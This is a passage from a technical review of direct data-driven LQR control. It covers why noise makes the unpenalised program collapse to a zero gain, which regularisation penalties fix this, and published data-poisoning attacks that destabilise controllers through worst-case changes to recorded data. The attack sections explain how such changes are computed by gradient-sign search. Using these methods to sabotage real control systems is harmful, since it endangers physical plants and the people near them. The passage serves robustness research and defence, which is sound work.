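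The theorem applies to exact optimisation, but numerical solvers have limited precision. Simulated "clean" data contain rounding errors of around 10⁻¹⁶, which in principle already allow the trivial solution. That solution would need weights of around 10¹⁶, which a solver working to the same precision presumably cannot find. This would explain why the program works so well in noise-free tests.

### The same record in an indirect design

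Least squares does not have this freedom. Fitted to the three transitions, it spreads the error over both parameters and gives a = 1.2 + ε/3 and b = 1 + ε/3. The LQR gain for this model is close to the correct one, as expected from the smoothness results of Mania and colleagues.

| Error ε in the third next state | Largest weight in direct G | Direct gain | True loop, direct | Indirect gain | True loop, indirect |
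|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not unique | −0.7935 | 0.4065 | −0.7935 | 0.4065 |
| 0.001 | 1,201 | 0 | 1.2 | −0.7937 | 0.4063 |
| 0.01 | 121 | 0 | 1.2 | −0.7951 | 0.4049 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 0 | 1.2 | −0.8083 | 0.3917 |

The indirect gain changes by about 0.15ε. The direct gain jumps from −0.79 to 0 for any nonzero ε, so it has no derivative at the clean record. Once there is noise, the derivative exists and is zero. A designer who measured sensitivity on a noisy record would therefore find a gain that does not react to the data and looks perfectly robust.

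This record is also good, with a σmin(Γ) of 1, compared with 0.031 for the badly conditioned record of the previous section. The collapse does not come from inverting a nearly singular matrix, so the usual warning sign, a small σmin(Γ), is absent.

### Stable and unstable systems

If the system is stable on its own, a zero gain keeps it stable and only performance suffers. For a = 0.5 and b = 1, the cost is 1.33 with zero gain and 1.13 with the best gain. For a = 0.95, the cost is 10.3 with zero gain and 1.55 with the best gain. If the system is unstable on its own, a zero gain leaves it unstable, so the design fails to stabilise it.

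De Persis and Tesi had given a condition in 2020 under which the program's gain is sure to stabilise the system. It requires a number η ≥ 1 such that

Ψ ⪯ (1 − 1/η)I, where Ψ = WMWᵀ − ZMWᵀ − WMZᵀ and M = GPGᵀ

They also derived a bound on the excess cost and remarked that it converges to zero as the noise does. For this program, that remark fails. Zeng and colleagues proved as a corollary that Ψ = AAᵀ with probability one, however small the noise, because G grows as fast as W shrinks. In the example, Ψ is (WG)² = 1.44 for every ε. An unstable system has ‖AAᵀ‖ above 1, so the condition almost never holds for it. In effect, the condition certifies the gain only when the system needs no stabilising. (It is somewhat stricter than that, since a stable A can also stretch some vectors and fail the condition.)

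The 2020 paper does contain a practical safeguard. A designer who knows a bound δ on the size of W can check from the data whether

δ²‖M‖ + 2δ‖ZM‖ ≤ 1 − 1/η

In the example, with δ = 0.01, the left side is about 4.3 for the collapsed design, so the check correctly rejects it. For the indirect design, the left side is about 0.013, so the check passes. If δ is a true bound, no collapsed design for an unstable system can pass, because δ‖G‖ is at least ‖WG‖ = ‖A‖, which exceeds 1.

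De Persis and Tesi had come across the trivial solution when testing two more robust versions of the program on 100 random systems with three states. Under very heavy noise, both versions gave stabilising gains for 76% of the systems, whatever the noise level. They explained that 76 of the systems were stable without control, and that both versions were returning K = 0 with XG = I, UG = 0 and ZG = 0. Zeng and colleagues showed that, without a penalty, the trivial solution can arise without heavy noise.

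Their main simulation uses a barely unstable two-state system, with a spectral radius of 1.01. They recorded 50 samples with inputs of variance 1. Without noise, the program returned the correct gain, (−0.7112, −0.2046). With noise of variance 0.00001 (a standard deviation of about 0.003), it returned (0, 0), which left the closed loop unstable.

### Errors in the measurements

Zeng and colleagues state that measurement noise also makes the gain zero with probability one if every recorded state carries an independent Gaussian error. If δₜ is the sensor error at time t, the recorded states satisfy the system equation up to a mismatch of δₜ₊₁ − Aδₜ, which plays the role of W. The collapse requires only that this mismatch be linearly independent of the recorded states and inputs. In the harmless case mentioned earlier, each sensor error is A times the previous one, so the mismatch is zero.

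In the three-transition example, the value 2.21 could equally come from a gust that moved the state or a sensor that misread it. The recorded data would be the same in both cases, so the design would give the same result.

### Formulations that escape

Zeng and colleagues limit their result to the basic program and the version with the size penalty. They say it does not cover finite-horizon problems or direct formulations equivalent to fitting a model and then solving LQR.

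Dörfler and colleagues obtained such a formulation by requiring ΠG = 0, which removes the part of G that has no effect on the gain. In the example this rules out any multiple of (1, 1, −1), and each gain K then has a single G:

G = ((2 − K)/3, (2K − 1)/3, (1 + K)/3)

For K = 0 this is (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), and ZG is 1.203, so the program now rejects K = 0 because it leaves the loop unstable. For other gains, ZG is the closed loop of the least-squares model. Dörfler and colleagues proved that this design stabilises the system once the signal-to-noise ratio σmin(Γ)/‖W‖ is large enough, whatever pattern the noise has, and that the relative excess cost shrinks at least as fast as the inverse of that ratio. In the example the ratio is 100.

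Another formulation never introduces the free part. Zhao, Chiuso and Dörfler (2025), in *Regularization for Covariance Parameterization of Direct Data-Driven LQR Control*, write

[K; I] = ΦV, where Φ = ΓΓᵀ/T

Φ is the sample covariance of the recorded inputs and states, and it is square and invertible when Γ has full row rank, so each gain has exactly one V. V has n + m rows however long the record is, whereas G has one row per sample. In the example, V = (2K − 1, 2 − K), which gives the same G as above. The noise enters this program only through WΓᵀ/T, its average product with the recorded inputs and states. Zhao and colleagues show that the variance of this average falls in proportion to 1/T if the system settles into a steady state, so a longer record helps here. Zhang and colleagues add a ridge term to Φ, which keeps V unique even when Γ lacks full row rank.

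Both formulations avoid this collapse by giving the same answer as the indirect design. Their answer therefore depends smoothly on the data again, but skipping the model no longer changes the result.

Esmzad and Modares (2024), in *Direct Data-Driven Discounted Infinite Horizon Linear Quadratic Regulator with Robustness Guarantees*, instead keep the noise in the description of the closed loop. They assume Gaussian noise and treat WG as a random disturbance that multiplies the state. This adds a term to the design problem that depends on the noise covariance and discourages large weights, so the designer does not have to tune a penalty. In simulations of an active car suspension, the method was more robust and closer to the optimal cost than earlier direct designs. *Direct Data Driven Control Using Noisy Measurements* also covers sensor noise. Its program minimises the steady-state covariance,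 and it showed similar improvements on the suspension and on a rotary inverted pendulum.

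## Worst-case changes to the data compared with random noise

In designs that avoid the collapse, the controller gain varies smoothly with the data, so small random errors change it only slightly. But the damage depends on both the size of the errors and their arrangement across the record, and a simulation with random noise almost never produces the worst arrangement.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

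Suppose a designer records 100 separate transitions of the scalar system with a = 1.2 and b = 1, all from state 1. Half use the input 1 and reach state 2.2, and the other half use the input −1 and reach state 0.2. The designer fits a and b by least squares and sets K = −a/b. For this record, the fitted a is the average of all the next states, and the fitted b is half the gap between the averages of the two groups. Clean data give K = −1.2 and a closed loop of 0.

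Each next state may now be wrong by up to ε. If every 2.2 is too low by ε and every 0.2 is too high by ε, the overall average stays the same, so the fitted a is still 1.2. The fitted b falls to 1 − ε, because the errors narrow the gap between the two values. The gain becomes −1.2/(1 − ε), which reaches −2.2, the edge of stability, at ε = 0.45. No other pattern of errors destabilises the loop with a smaller ε. A longer record doesn't raise this limit, even with 10,000 transitions.

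If the sign of each error is random instead, most of the errors cancel. For one record in six to give an unstable loop, ε has to be about 4.1 with 100 transitions and about 41 with 10,000. The worst case is the same for both lengths, so a designer who tested only with random noise would wrongly conclude that the longer record is ten times safer.

A weak actuator would produce exactly the worst pattern, without any attacker, if it delivered only 55% of each commanded input during the experiment and worked normally afterwards.

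The earlier comparison of matching and random signs, made for derivatives of equal size, extends to derivatives of different sizes. Let dᵢ be the derivative of a real closed-loop eigenvalue with respect to entry i of the record. To first order, errors of size ε move the eigenvalue by ε·Σ|dᵢ| if each error has the same sign as its dᵢ, and typically by ε·√(Σdᵢ²) if the signs are random. With N entries, the first shift is at most √N times the second.

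The usual measures of noise do not distinguish worst-case changes from random noise. Sasahara (2023) points out in *Adversarial Attacks to Direct Data-driven Control for Destabilization* that when a system has one input, every pattern of +ε and −ε over T samples has the same largest singular value, ε√T. A stability guarantee that depends on the noise only through its largest singular value, like that of Dörfler and colleagues, therefore treats harmful and harmless patterns alike.

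### Searching for the worst change

In the scalar example one can read the worst pattern off the formulas. For larger designs Sasahara searches for it numerically, by maximising the closed loop's spectral radius over all changes Δ within the bound:

maximise ρ(A + BK(D + Δ)) subject to |Δᵢⱼ| ≤ ε for every entry

K(D + Δ) is the gain that the direct LQR program, including a penalty, returns for the altered record, so each evaluation of the objective requires solving a design problem. If the maximum is above 1, some change within the bound produces a gain that destabilises the true system.

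The single-step version, which Sasahara calls the directed gradient sign method, replaces ρ by its first-order approximation. That approximation is a sum with one term per entry, so it is largest when every entry changes by the full ε in the direction that raises ρ:

Δ = ε · sign(∇ρ)

where ∇ρ holds the derivative of ρ with respect to each entry of the record. The rule comes from image classification, where the same formula picks the change to a picture's pixels. Here the derivative has to pass through the whole design problem, which implicit differentiation makes affordable.

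The repeated version takes many smaller steps. After each step, it solves the design problem again for the altered record and computes a new gradient. If an entry of the perturbation moves beyond the bound, the algorithm resets it to ε or −ε, which is called projection. The search ends when ρ reaches 1 or after 50 steps.

Both versions can miss the worst change, because the problem is not convex. In the scalar record, the clean closed loop is 0, and changing the data can move it up or down at the same initial rate, 1.2 per unit of ε. If it moves down, it reaches −1 at ε = 0.45. If it moves up, the single step needs ε = 5 to reach 1, and recomputing the gradient along the way lowers that to ε = 1. But a search that starts upwards and takes small steps never finds the smaller change, ε = 0.45, that takes the loop to −1.

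Sasahara therefore expects the repeated version to converge only to a local maximum. Anyone with the model can verify a destabilising change that the search finds by designing the controller from the altered record and computing its true closed loop. If the search finds none, a destabilising change may still exist, so the smallest ε at which the search succeeds is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest destabilising change.

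The search also assumes full knowledge of the system matrices A and B, the design algorithm and the clean data. Sasahara concedes that so powerful an adversary may be unrealistic and presents the result as an upper bound on the possible damage. Two further details affect how to read the numbers:

- In the 2025 experiments, the bound is relative to each data matrix. With ε = 0.005, every entry of Z may change by up to 0.5% of the largest entry of Z, and the same holds for X and U. An entry close to zero can therefore change by many times its own value.
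- The changes to X and Z are independent, whereas in a single continuous experiment a faulty sensor reading puts the same error in both. This makes the test somewhat harsher than a sensor fault, and a designer who compares X with Z would notice the mismatch.

### Results on benchmark systems

The first version of the test used a single system, an inverted pendulum with three states, and records of ten samples. Sasahara drew 50 records and looked for the smallest ε at which 80% of the resulting loops were unstable. Single-step changes reached that point with an ε about a tenth as large as random changes needed. The random changes took the full value +ε or −ε in every entry, which makes them a stronger comparison than noise spread between those limits.

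The 2025 study covers the six small benchmark systems mentioned earlier: motor position control, a car suspension, an inverted pendulum, aircraft pitch, a ball on a beam, and three connected tanks. The inputs and the starting state were random. Each record had T = 2(n + m) samples, twice the minimum for identifying the system. The certainty-equivalence penalty had weight γ = 1. Sasahara compared worst-case changes to the data with noise drawn uniformly between the limits, running 20 trials at each ε and recording the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the controller designed from altered data makes the true system unstable.

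The repeated search succeeded with the smallest changes on all six systems, and the single-step version needed slightly larger ones. At a comparable success rate, the repeated search's changes were about 10 times smaller than random noise for the motor, pendulum, ball and beam, and tanks, and about 100 times smaller for the suspension and aircraft.

The first-order estimate accounts for the smaller of these factors. A record with three states, one input and eight samples has 56 entries, and uniform noise between −ε and ε has a typical size of ε/√3. The worst-case change can then move an eigenvalue at most √(3 × 56) (about 13) times as far as typical noise does. A factor of 100 exceeds this estimate, and Sasahara does not explain why two systems differ so much from the others. Curvature may contribute, since the first-order approximation can be far off for a badly conditioned record. The factor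 also depends on which success rate one compares.

One record from the three-tank system shows how such a change affects the closed loop. This demonstration used a much weaker penalty (γ = 0.0001) and ε = 0.005.

| | Closed-loop or open-loop eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| Tanks without control | 0.97, 0.96, 0.90 |
| Controller from clean data | 0.0012, 0.0003, 0.0001 |
| Controller from altered data | 1.0016, 0.4723, 0.1550 |

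The controller designed from clean data removes almost any deviation within one step, and by the usual eigenvalue measure it has nearly the largest stability margin possible. Changes to the data of at most half a percent of its range are enough to make the resulting design unstable. The tanks are stable without any control, so the controller learned from the changed data is worse than none.

However, the loop is only slightly unstable. Its growth factor is 1.0016 per 0.1-second step, so a deviation takes about 43 seconds to double, which would often leave time to notice and switch the controller off. The instability is this mild partly because the search stops as soon as ρ reaches 1. The attack success rate also measures only how easily a design fails, not how badly, since it counts a loop with ρ = 1.001 and a loop with ρ = 3 as the same failure.

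The experiments also all use short records and an input weight of only 0.01, which favours large gains. Both choices probably make the designs more sensitive. Twenty trials per point are enough to separate factors of 10 and 100, but not to measure a success rate precisely. If the true failure rate is 10%, about one set of 20 trials in eight will have no failures.

### Without the exact record

Sasahara then repeated the search without the recorded data, but still with A, B and the algorithm known. Sasahara simulated a record with random inputs, computed the worst change for it, and applied that change to the real record. The changes had to be 10 to 100 times larger than with full knowledge to reach a similar success rate, but in most cases they still did more damage than random noise. The 2023 paper found some transfer even when the penalty weight also had to be guessed.

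The scalar example suggests why the worst pattern loses so much of its effect on a different record. In that example, the pattern lowers the next state after each input of 1 and raises it after each input of −1. On a record with a different input sequence, the same pattern has the wrong sign about half the time, so its errors cancel like random ones. Any effect that carries over must come from features that different records of the same system share.

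Sasahara concludes that keeping the training data confidential is a practical defence. The experiment supports this for changes that someone computes in advance without seeing the data. Confidentiality does not help with the weak actuator, because its errors follow the real inputs whether or not anyone has seen them.

### Other designs and other kinds of access

Worst-case changes also do more damage than random ones outside the design method Sasahara studied. Russo and Proutiere (2021) studied virtual reference feedback tuning in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods (Extended version)*. In this method, the designer specifies how the closed loop should respond and then, without building a model of the system, fits the controller's parameters by least squares so that the controller would have produced the recorded inputs. The attacker has the data and knows the tuning objective,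 but does not know the system. Russo and Proutiere limited the total size of the changes relative to the total size of the signal, instead of limiting the change to each entry.

The test used a simulated flexible transmission, with 512 recorded samples and a controller with six parameters. It compared a simple pulse as the experiment's input with a random signal, which excites the system more thoroughly. The table gives the share of 512 simulations in which the loop became unstable, for three sizes of change to the recorded outputs.

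| Experiment's input | Change to inputs | Outputs changed by 1% | By 3.7% | By 5.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pulse | 10% | 0.78% | 13.9% | 0.78% |
| Pulse | 20% | 47.1% | 19.8% | 1.56% |
| Random | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 10% | 0% | 34.4% | 75.2% |
| Random | 20% | 0% | 54.7% | 88.9% |

White noise at 20% of the input signal, by contrast, barely changed the fit. Loops almost never became unstable when the recorded inputs were left unchanged, and Russo and Proutiere infer that a strict integrity check on the input data would remove much of the risk. That inference applies only to this plant and to output changes of up to 5.7%.

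The comparison between the two experiments is harder to interpret. Russo and Proutiere proved that a given change to the data can shift the parameters less when the signals are more exciting, yet the random input led to far more unstable loops than the pulse did. Part of the reason may be that their search maximises the designer's fitting error, and a controller that fits badly need not be unstable. With the pulse, the fitting error rose quickly as the changes grew, while the share of unstable loops fell. The instability in the table is therefore a by-product of another objective, and a search aimed at the eigenvalues could rank the two experiments differently.

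In an appendix, Russo and Proutiere did target the eigenvalues. They tested De Persis and Tesi's direct program, without a penalty, on the chemical reactor from the original paper, and changed only the recorded inputs. Destabilising the reactor took smaller changes with 50 samples than with 15, and they judged the method somewhat less robust than virtual reference feedback tuning. The result is probably due at least in part to the missing penalty. An error in the recorded inputs acts like noise that enters through B, and the unpenalised program can exploit such noise more easily in a longer record.

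*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) considered data poisoning against an LQR learner that fits a model and a cost function to recorded data. The attacker changes only the recorded costs, so the learner still estimates A and B correctly but optimises the wrong objective. This paper predates Russo and Proutiere's analysis, which they believed was the first of data poisoning against data-driven control.

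In *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) studied a data-driven predictive controller, which has no fixed linear gain. It repeatedly plans the next inputs, here 25 steps ahead, by mixing recorded trajectories so that the mixture agrees with the latest measurements and respects limits on inputs and outputs. The attacker has full knowledge of the controller's settings and changes only the latest output measurements, not the stored record.

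In a simulation of a quadrotor flying a circle, the computed changes to the data raised the tracking error to more than ten times the level that random changes of the same size caused. A linear system of two masses joined by springs was less sensitive. This comparison measures tracking error, not how often the loop became unstable.

*Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies the reverse case, in which the learner is an adversary. The adversary uses data to find the feedback that disturbs an aircraft most for a given effort. The defender knows the aircraft's dynamics and adds a feedback signal while the adversary is recording, so the adversary learns the best attack on a slightly different aircraft. Because the data accurately describe that other aircraft, the outcome does not depend on the learning algorithm, and the defender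 can compute it in advance. In the simulation, two published algorithms converged to the predicted gain.

With the adversary's effort weighted at 0.6, eight of the ten entries of the learned gain fell below 25% of their original values. The practical benefit was small, since the total squared deviation of the aircraft's state fell by only about 4%. At a weight of 0.2 the benefit was large, because the attack learned from undistorted data made the aircraft unstable while the one learned from distorted data left it stable.

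Fotiadis and colleagues note that the same method can mislead an honest designer, and that this problem is mathematically easier. In their setting, the distortion acts on the physical system during the experiment, whereas in Sasahara's it is applied to the recorded data. Large feedback signals are penalised, but individual entries are not bounded. A least-squares fit to the resulting record leaves no residual, so the learner cannot detect the distortion from fitting errors.

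### How realistic full knowledge is

Sasahara lists more assumptions than the attack needs. Anyone with a clean and sufficiently rich record can compute A and B from it, so the search needs only the record, the design algorithm and its settings. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a construction that guarantees instability from the data alone, without a model of the system. An insider with access to the design files would have the record, algorithm and settings, but an outsider usually would not. The transfer experiments show how much less an outsider can do with small changes.

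Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, assume that an adversary can reach only the part of the output data in unprotected storage, rather than every entry, but can change that part without limit. They prove that the dataset alone cannot reveal such changes, and that the unprotected part is then worthless for designing a controller with worst-case guarantees. Sasahara's setting relies heavily on the bound ε, which a designer has to justify separately, for instance from the accuracy of the sensors or from how well someone has checked the data.

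For a designer who worries more about faults than attackers, the test is difficult to use because it needs the true A and B, which are unknown in practice. The designer can instead simulate records from a fitted model, search for the worst change to each, and see how small it is. The result depends on how accurate the model is, and a local search can overstate, but not understate, how large a change the design tolerates. But the test can expose a fragile design that would pass any number of trials with random noise. It gives little information about how likely a failure is in ordinary operation, for which the probability bounds of Anguluri and colleagues are better suited.

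Worst-case search is probably most useful for comparing designs. Yu and colleagues point out that theorems show penalties can stabilise a data-driven predictive controller, but not how large the weights should be. They propose computing the worst-case performance for each candidate weight and using it to choose. The same procedure would work for the weights γ, η and α in direct and indirect LQR.

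## Penalising the part of the solution that only fits noise

The direct design collapses to a zero gain because it can change its weights G without changing the gain. The certainty-equivalence penalty γ‖ΠG‖² discourages such changes. Dörfler and colleagues derived it by looking for a direct program that would give the same controller as fitting a model first.

### Splitting G in two

The weights must satisfy [K; I] = ΓG. Any G that does so splits into two parts:

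G = Γ†ΓG + (I − Γ†Γ)G = Γ†[K; I] + ΠG

Choosing K determines the gain part, Γ†[K; I]. The free part, ΠG, can be any matrix whose columns lie in the null space of Γ, because ΓΠ = Γ − ΓΓ†Γ = 0. It therefore has no effect on K, but it can still change ZG, the apparent closed loop.

With noise W in the record, Z = [B A]Γ + W, and therefore

ZΠ = [B A]ΓΠ + WΠ = WΠ

This is zero on clean data, so the free part does not affect anything the program computes, but on noisy data the free part multiplies only the noise.

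A designer doesn't know W but can compute ZΠ, because it equals Z − [B̂ Â]Γ. Its entries are the residuals of the least-squares fit, which are the differences between the recorded next states and the ones the fitted model predicts. In the three-transition example, with an error of 0.01 in the third next state, the residuals are −0.0033, −0.0033 and 0.0033. The free part of the collapsed design is 120.33 times the weights (1, 1, −1). Multiplying the residuals by these scaled weights and summing gives −1.2033, which cancels the fitted model's a of 1.2033.

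If ΠG = 0, only the gain part remains, and the equivalence with indirect design takes one line:

ZG = ZΓ†[K; I] = [B̂ Â][K; I] = Â + B̂K

The apparent closed loop is now the closed loop of the least-squares model. The direct program with ΠG = 0 and the indirect design have the same objective and other constraints, so they have the same solutions. *Data-Driven Covariance Steering Control Design* (2023) uses the same split to control the spread of the state over a finite number of steps, with a separate G for each step.

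### What a finite weight does

Requiring ΠG = 0 is the extreme case. A finite γ lets the design use the noise at a price, which Klädtke, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effect of Quadratic Regularization in Direct Data-Driven LQR*, worked out. They asked how small the penalty can be if the program is to pair a given gain K with a given apparent closed loop ZG. They used the version γ·tr(ΠGPGᵀ), which weights the squared free part by the spread P and keeps the problem convex. For a record of T samples the answer is

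(γ/T) · ‖Σ^(−1/2)(ZG − Â − B̂K)P^(1/2)‖²

where ‖·‖² is here the sum of squared entries and Σ is the covariance of the residuals. The price rises with the square of the gap between the apparent loop and the model's loop. It is steep in directions where the model fits the record closely and low where the fit is poor. The formula assumes that X, U and Z stacked together have full row rank. Klädtke and colleagues point out that measurement noise, nonlinearity or a system that drifts over time can also bring this about, so the penalty covers more than process noise.

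For a one-state system, the formula reduces to γP times the squared gap, divided by the sum of squared residuals. That sum is ε²/3 in the example, or 0.000033. The collapsed design has P = 1 and a gap of 1.2033, so the penalty for exploiting the noise is about 43,440γ.

Exploiting smaller errors requires larger weights, which incur a larger penalty. The penalty on the collapsed design is about 456γ with ε = 0.1 and about 4.3 million γ with ε = 0.001. It is therefore largest where the unpenalised program gives the most absurd results.

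Without the penalty, the collapsed design has a cost of 1 and the least-squares design has a cost of 1.954. The least-squares design has the lower cost once 43,440γ exceeds 0.954, or γ exceeds about 0.000022. The program can also return a design that uses the noise a little.

The noise acts as a second input, and the penalty gives it a weight of 3γ/ε², compared with a weight of 1 on the real input. For ε = 0.01, the two weights are equal at γ ≈ 0.000033. Solving the LQR problem with both inputs at this ε gives the following results.

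| γ | Gain K | Apparent loop ZG | True loop | Cost according to the program | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.000001 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 1.17 | 1.04 | infinite |
| 0.00001 | −0.24 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 1.28 | 15.0 |
| 0.0001 | −0.63 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 1.76 | 2.07 |
| 0.001 | −0.77 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 1.93 | 1.95 |
| very large | −0.795 | 0.406 | 0.405 | 1.95 | 1.95 |

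As γ increases, the gain moves smoothly from zero to the least-squares gain. The true loop becomes stable at γ ≈ 0.000008, well before the least-squares design comes out ahead in the two-way comparison. At γ = 0.00001, however, the loop is barely stable and its cost is almost eight times the optimum, which the program's own figure of 1.28 does not reveal. A designer can detect the problem by comparing ZG with Â + B̂K, since any difference between them is control that comes only from the noise.

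The stability threshold for this record is roughly 0.08ε². For any fixed γ above zero, the penalty on the noise input therefore grows without limit as ε shrinks, and the gain approaches the correct one, so even a very weak penalty removes the jump at the clean record.

γ must be larger when the errors are larger or the record is longer, because the sum of squared residuals grows with the number of samples. Klädtke and colleagues mention scaling γ with the record length as a remedy. γ can also be chosen relative to the sum of squared residuals. In the example, where the cost weights are 1, a γ of 0.001 is 30 times that sum and brings the gain within 3% of the least-squares gain.

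Dörfler and colleagues use the norm without the square, γ‖ΠG‖, which changes the behaviour at large weights. A squared penalty is negligible when the free part is very small, so the program always uses the noise a little and reaches the least-squares design only as γ grows without bound. Without the square, the penalty is proportional to the size of the free part, however small. Once γ exceeds a finite threshold, the penalty outweighs any gain from using the noise, and the solution is exactly the least-squares design. In the example this happens at about γ = 0.01. Dörfler and colleagues prove that below the threshold the program's optimal value is never above that of the indirect design. The table shows the same for the squared version, where the program's cost rises towards 1.95 from below.

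Klädtke and colleagues also used their formula to remove G from the program. On a two-state system, the original program with this penalty took 1.7 seconds for 30 samples and 62 seconds for 120, while the reformulated one took about half a second at every data length. The reformulated program uses the least-squares model and the covariance of its residuals as inputs, so it largely gives up the idea of designing without a model.

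### Why the design tolerates noise

When ΠG = 0, the weights G are the smallest that can represent the gain, so the error WG in the apparent closed loop stays small. In the example, the largest weight has magnitude 0.93, compared with 121 in the collapsed design.

Dörfler and colleagues turn this into a proof by comparing the cost on the fitted model with the cost on the real system. The truly optimal gain is among those the program can choose. If the noise is small enough, this gain costs at most η₂ times as much on the fitted model as on the real system, where η₂ is slightly above 1. Because the program picks the gain with the lowest cost on the model, the cost it finds is at most η₂ times the true optimum. They also show that the chosen gain stabilises the real system and costs at most η₁ times as much there as the program computed, so its real cost is at most η₁η₂ times the optimum.

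Both factors depend on the noise only through WG, which is now WΓ†[K; I]. Its norm is at most ‖[K; I]‖ divided by the signal-to-noise ratio σmin(Γ)/‖W‖. The cost found by the program limits how large K can be, so K can't grow enough to offset a high ratio. WG therefore shrinks as the ratio rises, and η₁ and η₂ approach 1. Without the condition on ΠG, WG need not shrink, since the collapsed design has WG = −A at every noise level.

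By this argument, the real cost for the three-transition record is at most 0.07% above the optimum. The actual excess is about 0.0004%. The bound shrinks in proportion to the noise, while the excess shrinks with the square of the noise, as Mania and colleagues had shown for small model errors.

The theorem guarantees that a sufficient signal-to-noise ratio exists, but the ratio depends on the unknown system, so a designer can't calculate it. The theorem also covers only designs with ΠG = 0, including those that the unsquared penalty produces above its threshold. It doesn't cover the intermediate rows of the table, where the design still partly fits the noise.

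For a particular record, the data-based stability check described earlier is more useful, provided the designer knows a bound on the noise. Dörfler and colleagues add that setting K = 0 in the program turns the same check into a test of whether the system is stable without control.

### What the penalty leaves alone

A perfect score on this penalty means that the design agrees with the least-squares model. It says nothing about whether that model is right.

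The badly conditioned record with inputs 1 and 2.1 has exactly n + m = 2 samples, so Γ is square and invertible, and Π = I − Γ⁻¹Γ = 0. The penalty is therefore zero for every G and every γ. With the 2% error in the second next state, the program returns the same destabilising gain as the indirect design, −0.08.

The weights behind this gain are 22.6 and −10.8, and they multiply any error in the data. γ does not penalise them because they belong to the gain part of G. If a longer record has nearly proportional inputs and states, Π is nonzero and the penalty stops the design from exploiting the residuals, but the model remains badly determined.

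More data helps when it improves the least-squares estimate. Zeng and colleagues note that formulations equivalent to the indirect design share its statistical consistency, so with process noise the gain converges to the true LQR gain as the record grows. The penalised design also shares the bias that sensor noise causes in least squares.

The fitted model may also be impossible to stabilise, for example if its b is zero and its a is above 1. The program with ΠG = 0 then has no solution, so the designer at least knows there is a problem. With a finite squared penalty and more than n + m noisy samples, the program can still return an answer by accepting a nonzero ΠG and using the noise to make the model appear stable. A designer who doesn't check the gap between ZG and Â + B̂K would miss the problem.

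### The numerical comparison

Dörfler and colleagues tested the design on a slightly unstable system with three states and three inputs. Each state grows by 1% per step on its own and is weakly coupled to its neighbours. The input weight was only 0.001, which favours stabilising gains. They ran 100 trials per setting, each using one experiment with 20 samples and random inputs of standard deviation 1.

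With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the unsquared penalty gave a stabilising controller in every trial once its weight reached 0.0028. The median excess cost was then 0.26%, and the worst was 0.94%. Increasing the weight further changed nothing, as the theory predicts.

They then varied the noise and compared three designs: certainty equivalence, the size penalty tr(GPGᵀ), which penalises all of G, and a mixed penalty, which is an equally weighted sum of ‖ΠG‖ and tr(GPGᵀ). Each cell gives the share of stabilising controllers and the median excess cost.

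| Noise standard deviation | Certainty equivalence | Size penalty | Mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100%, 0.0026% | 100%, 0.35% | 100%, 0.35% |
| 0.1 | 100%, 0.26% | 100%, 0.74% | 100%, 0.60% |
| 0.3 | 100%, 2.4% | 100%, 3.7% | 100%, 2.4% |
| 0.7 | 97%, 13.7% | 100%, 23.5% | 100%, 12.4% |
| 1 | 84%, 26.0% | 100%, 62.7% | 100%, 29.1% |

Certainty equivalence is clearly best when the noise is small, but the other designs are only about a third of a percent worse. As the noise approaches the size of the inputs, certainty equivalence begins to fail outright. The mixed penalty prevents all of these failures with little or no loss in median performance.

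The medians in the last two rows make certainty equivalence look better than it is, because Dörfler and colleagues defined the excess cost only for controllers that stabilise the system. At a noise level of 1, its median of 26.0% excludes the 16 trials in which the real cost was infinite. Including them would raise the median and probably put the mixed penalty ahead. However, a method that never fails in 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

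The system is also easy to control because it is only slightly unstable and has as many inputs as states, so the controller can act on each state directly. Zhao and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on the same system and also found that adding a well-tuned penalty to certainty equivalence increased the share of stabilising controllers and reduced the excess cost.

*On the Role of Regularization in Direct Data-Driven LQR Control*, a 2022 review by Dörfler, Tesi and De Persis, presents such penalties as a way to move gradually between direct and indirect design, and between certainty equivalence and robustness. This flexibility is the main practical reason to use a penalty here, because a designer who wants only the least-squares answer can get it without one by fitting the model and solving the Riccati equation.

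This freedom makes tuning a problem. Esmzad and Modares object that it is difficult to choose a weight that balances optimality and robustness. Their objection applies less to γ alone, because the controller converges to a known design as γ increases. It applies fully to a mixture, where the size penalty keeps pulling the gain away from the least-squares gain as its weight grows.

He and colleagues compared the penalised direct design at a fixed weight of 1 with certainty equivalence and two Bayesian designs, which average over plausible systems. They used one-state systems with a between 0.1 and 0.9 and records of 20 samples. The finite weight biases the controller, so the theoretical limit for unbiased controllers doesn't apply to it. Certainty equivalence stays fairly close to that limit. One of the Bayesian designs had the lowest average risk, but each of the other three designs did better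 for some values of a and b. All of these systems are stable without control, so a gain biased towards zero loses some performance but can't cause instability, whereas it can when a = 1.2.

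## Penalising the size of the solution or of the model

The certainty-equivalence penalty does not act on the part of G that determines the gain, so it does not help when a poor record forces that part to be large. Two other penalties do affect that part. The size penalty η·tr(GPGᵀ) applies to the whole of G, and the ridge penalty applies to the size of the fitted model.

### Why small weights help

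The true closed loop differs from the matrix ZG used in the program by WG, whose norm is at most ‖W‖‖G‖. The designer cannot change the errors W after the experiment, but many matrices G fit the same data, and choosing one with a smaller norm lowers this bound.

De Persis and Tesi made this precise in 2020 with the matrix Ψ from their stability condition. Replacing ZG with the true closed loop in the program's constraint adds exactly Ψ to the left side, and every term of Ψ contains M = GPGᵀ. Adding tr(M) to the objective therefore helps keep Ψ small, and the problem stays convex.

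The same condition, Ψ ⪯ (1 − 1/η₁)I, still guarantees that the gain stabilises the system. Under a similar condition for the truly optimal gain, with its own factor η₂, the relative excess cost is at most

η₁η₂ − 1 + η₁η₂ · tr(M*)/J*

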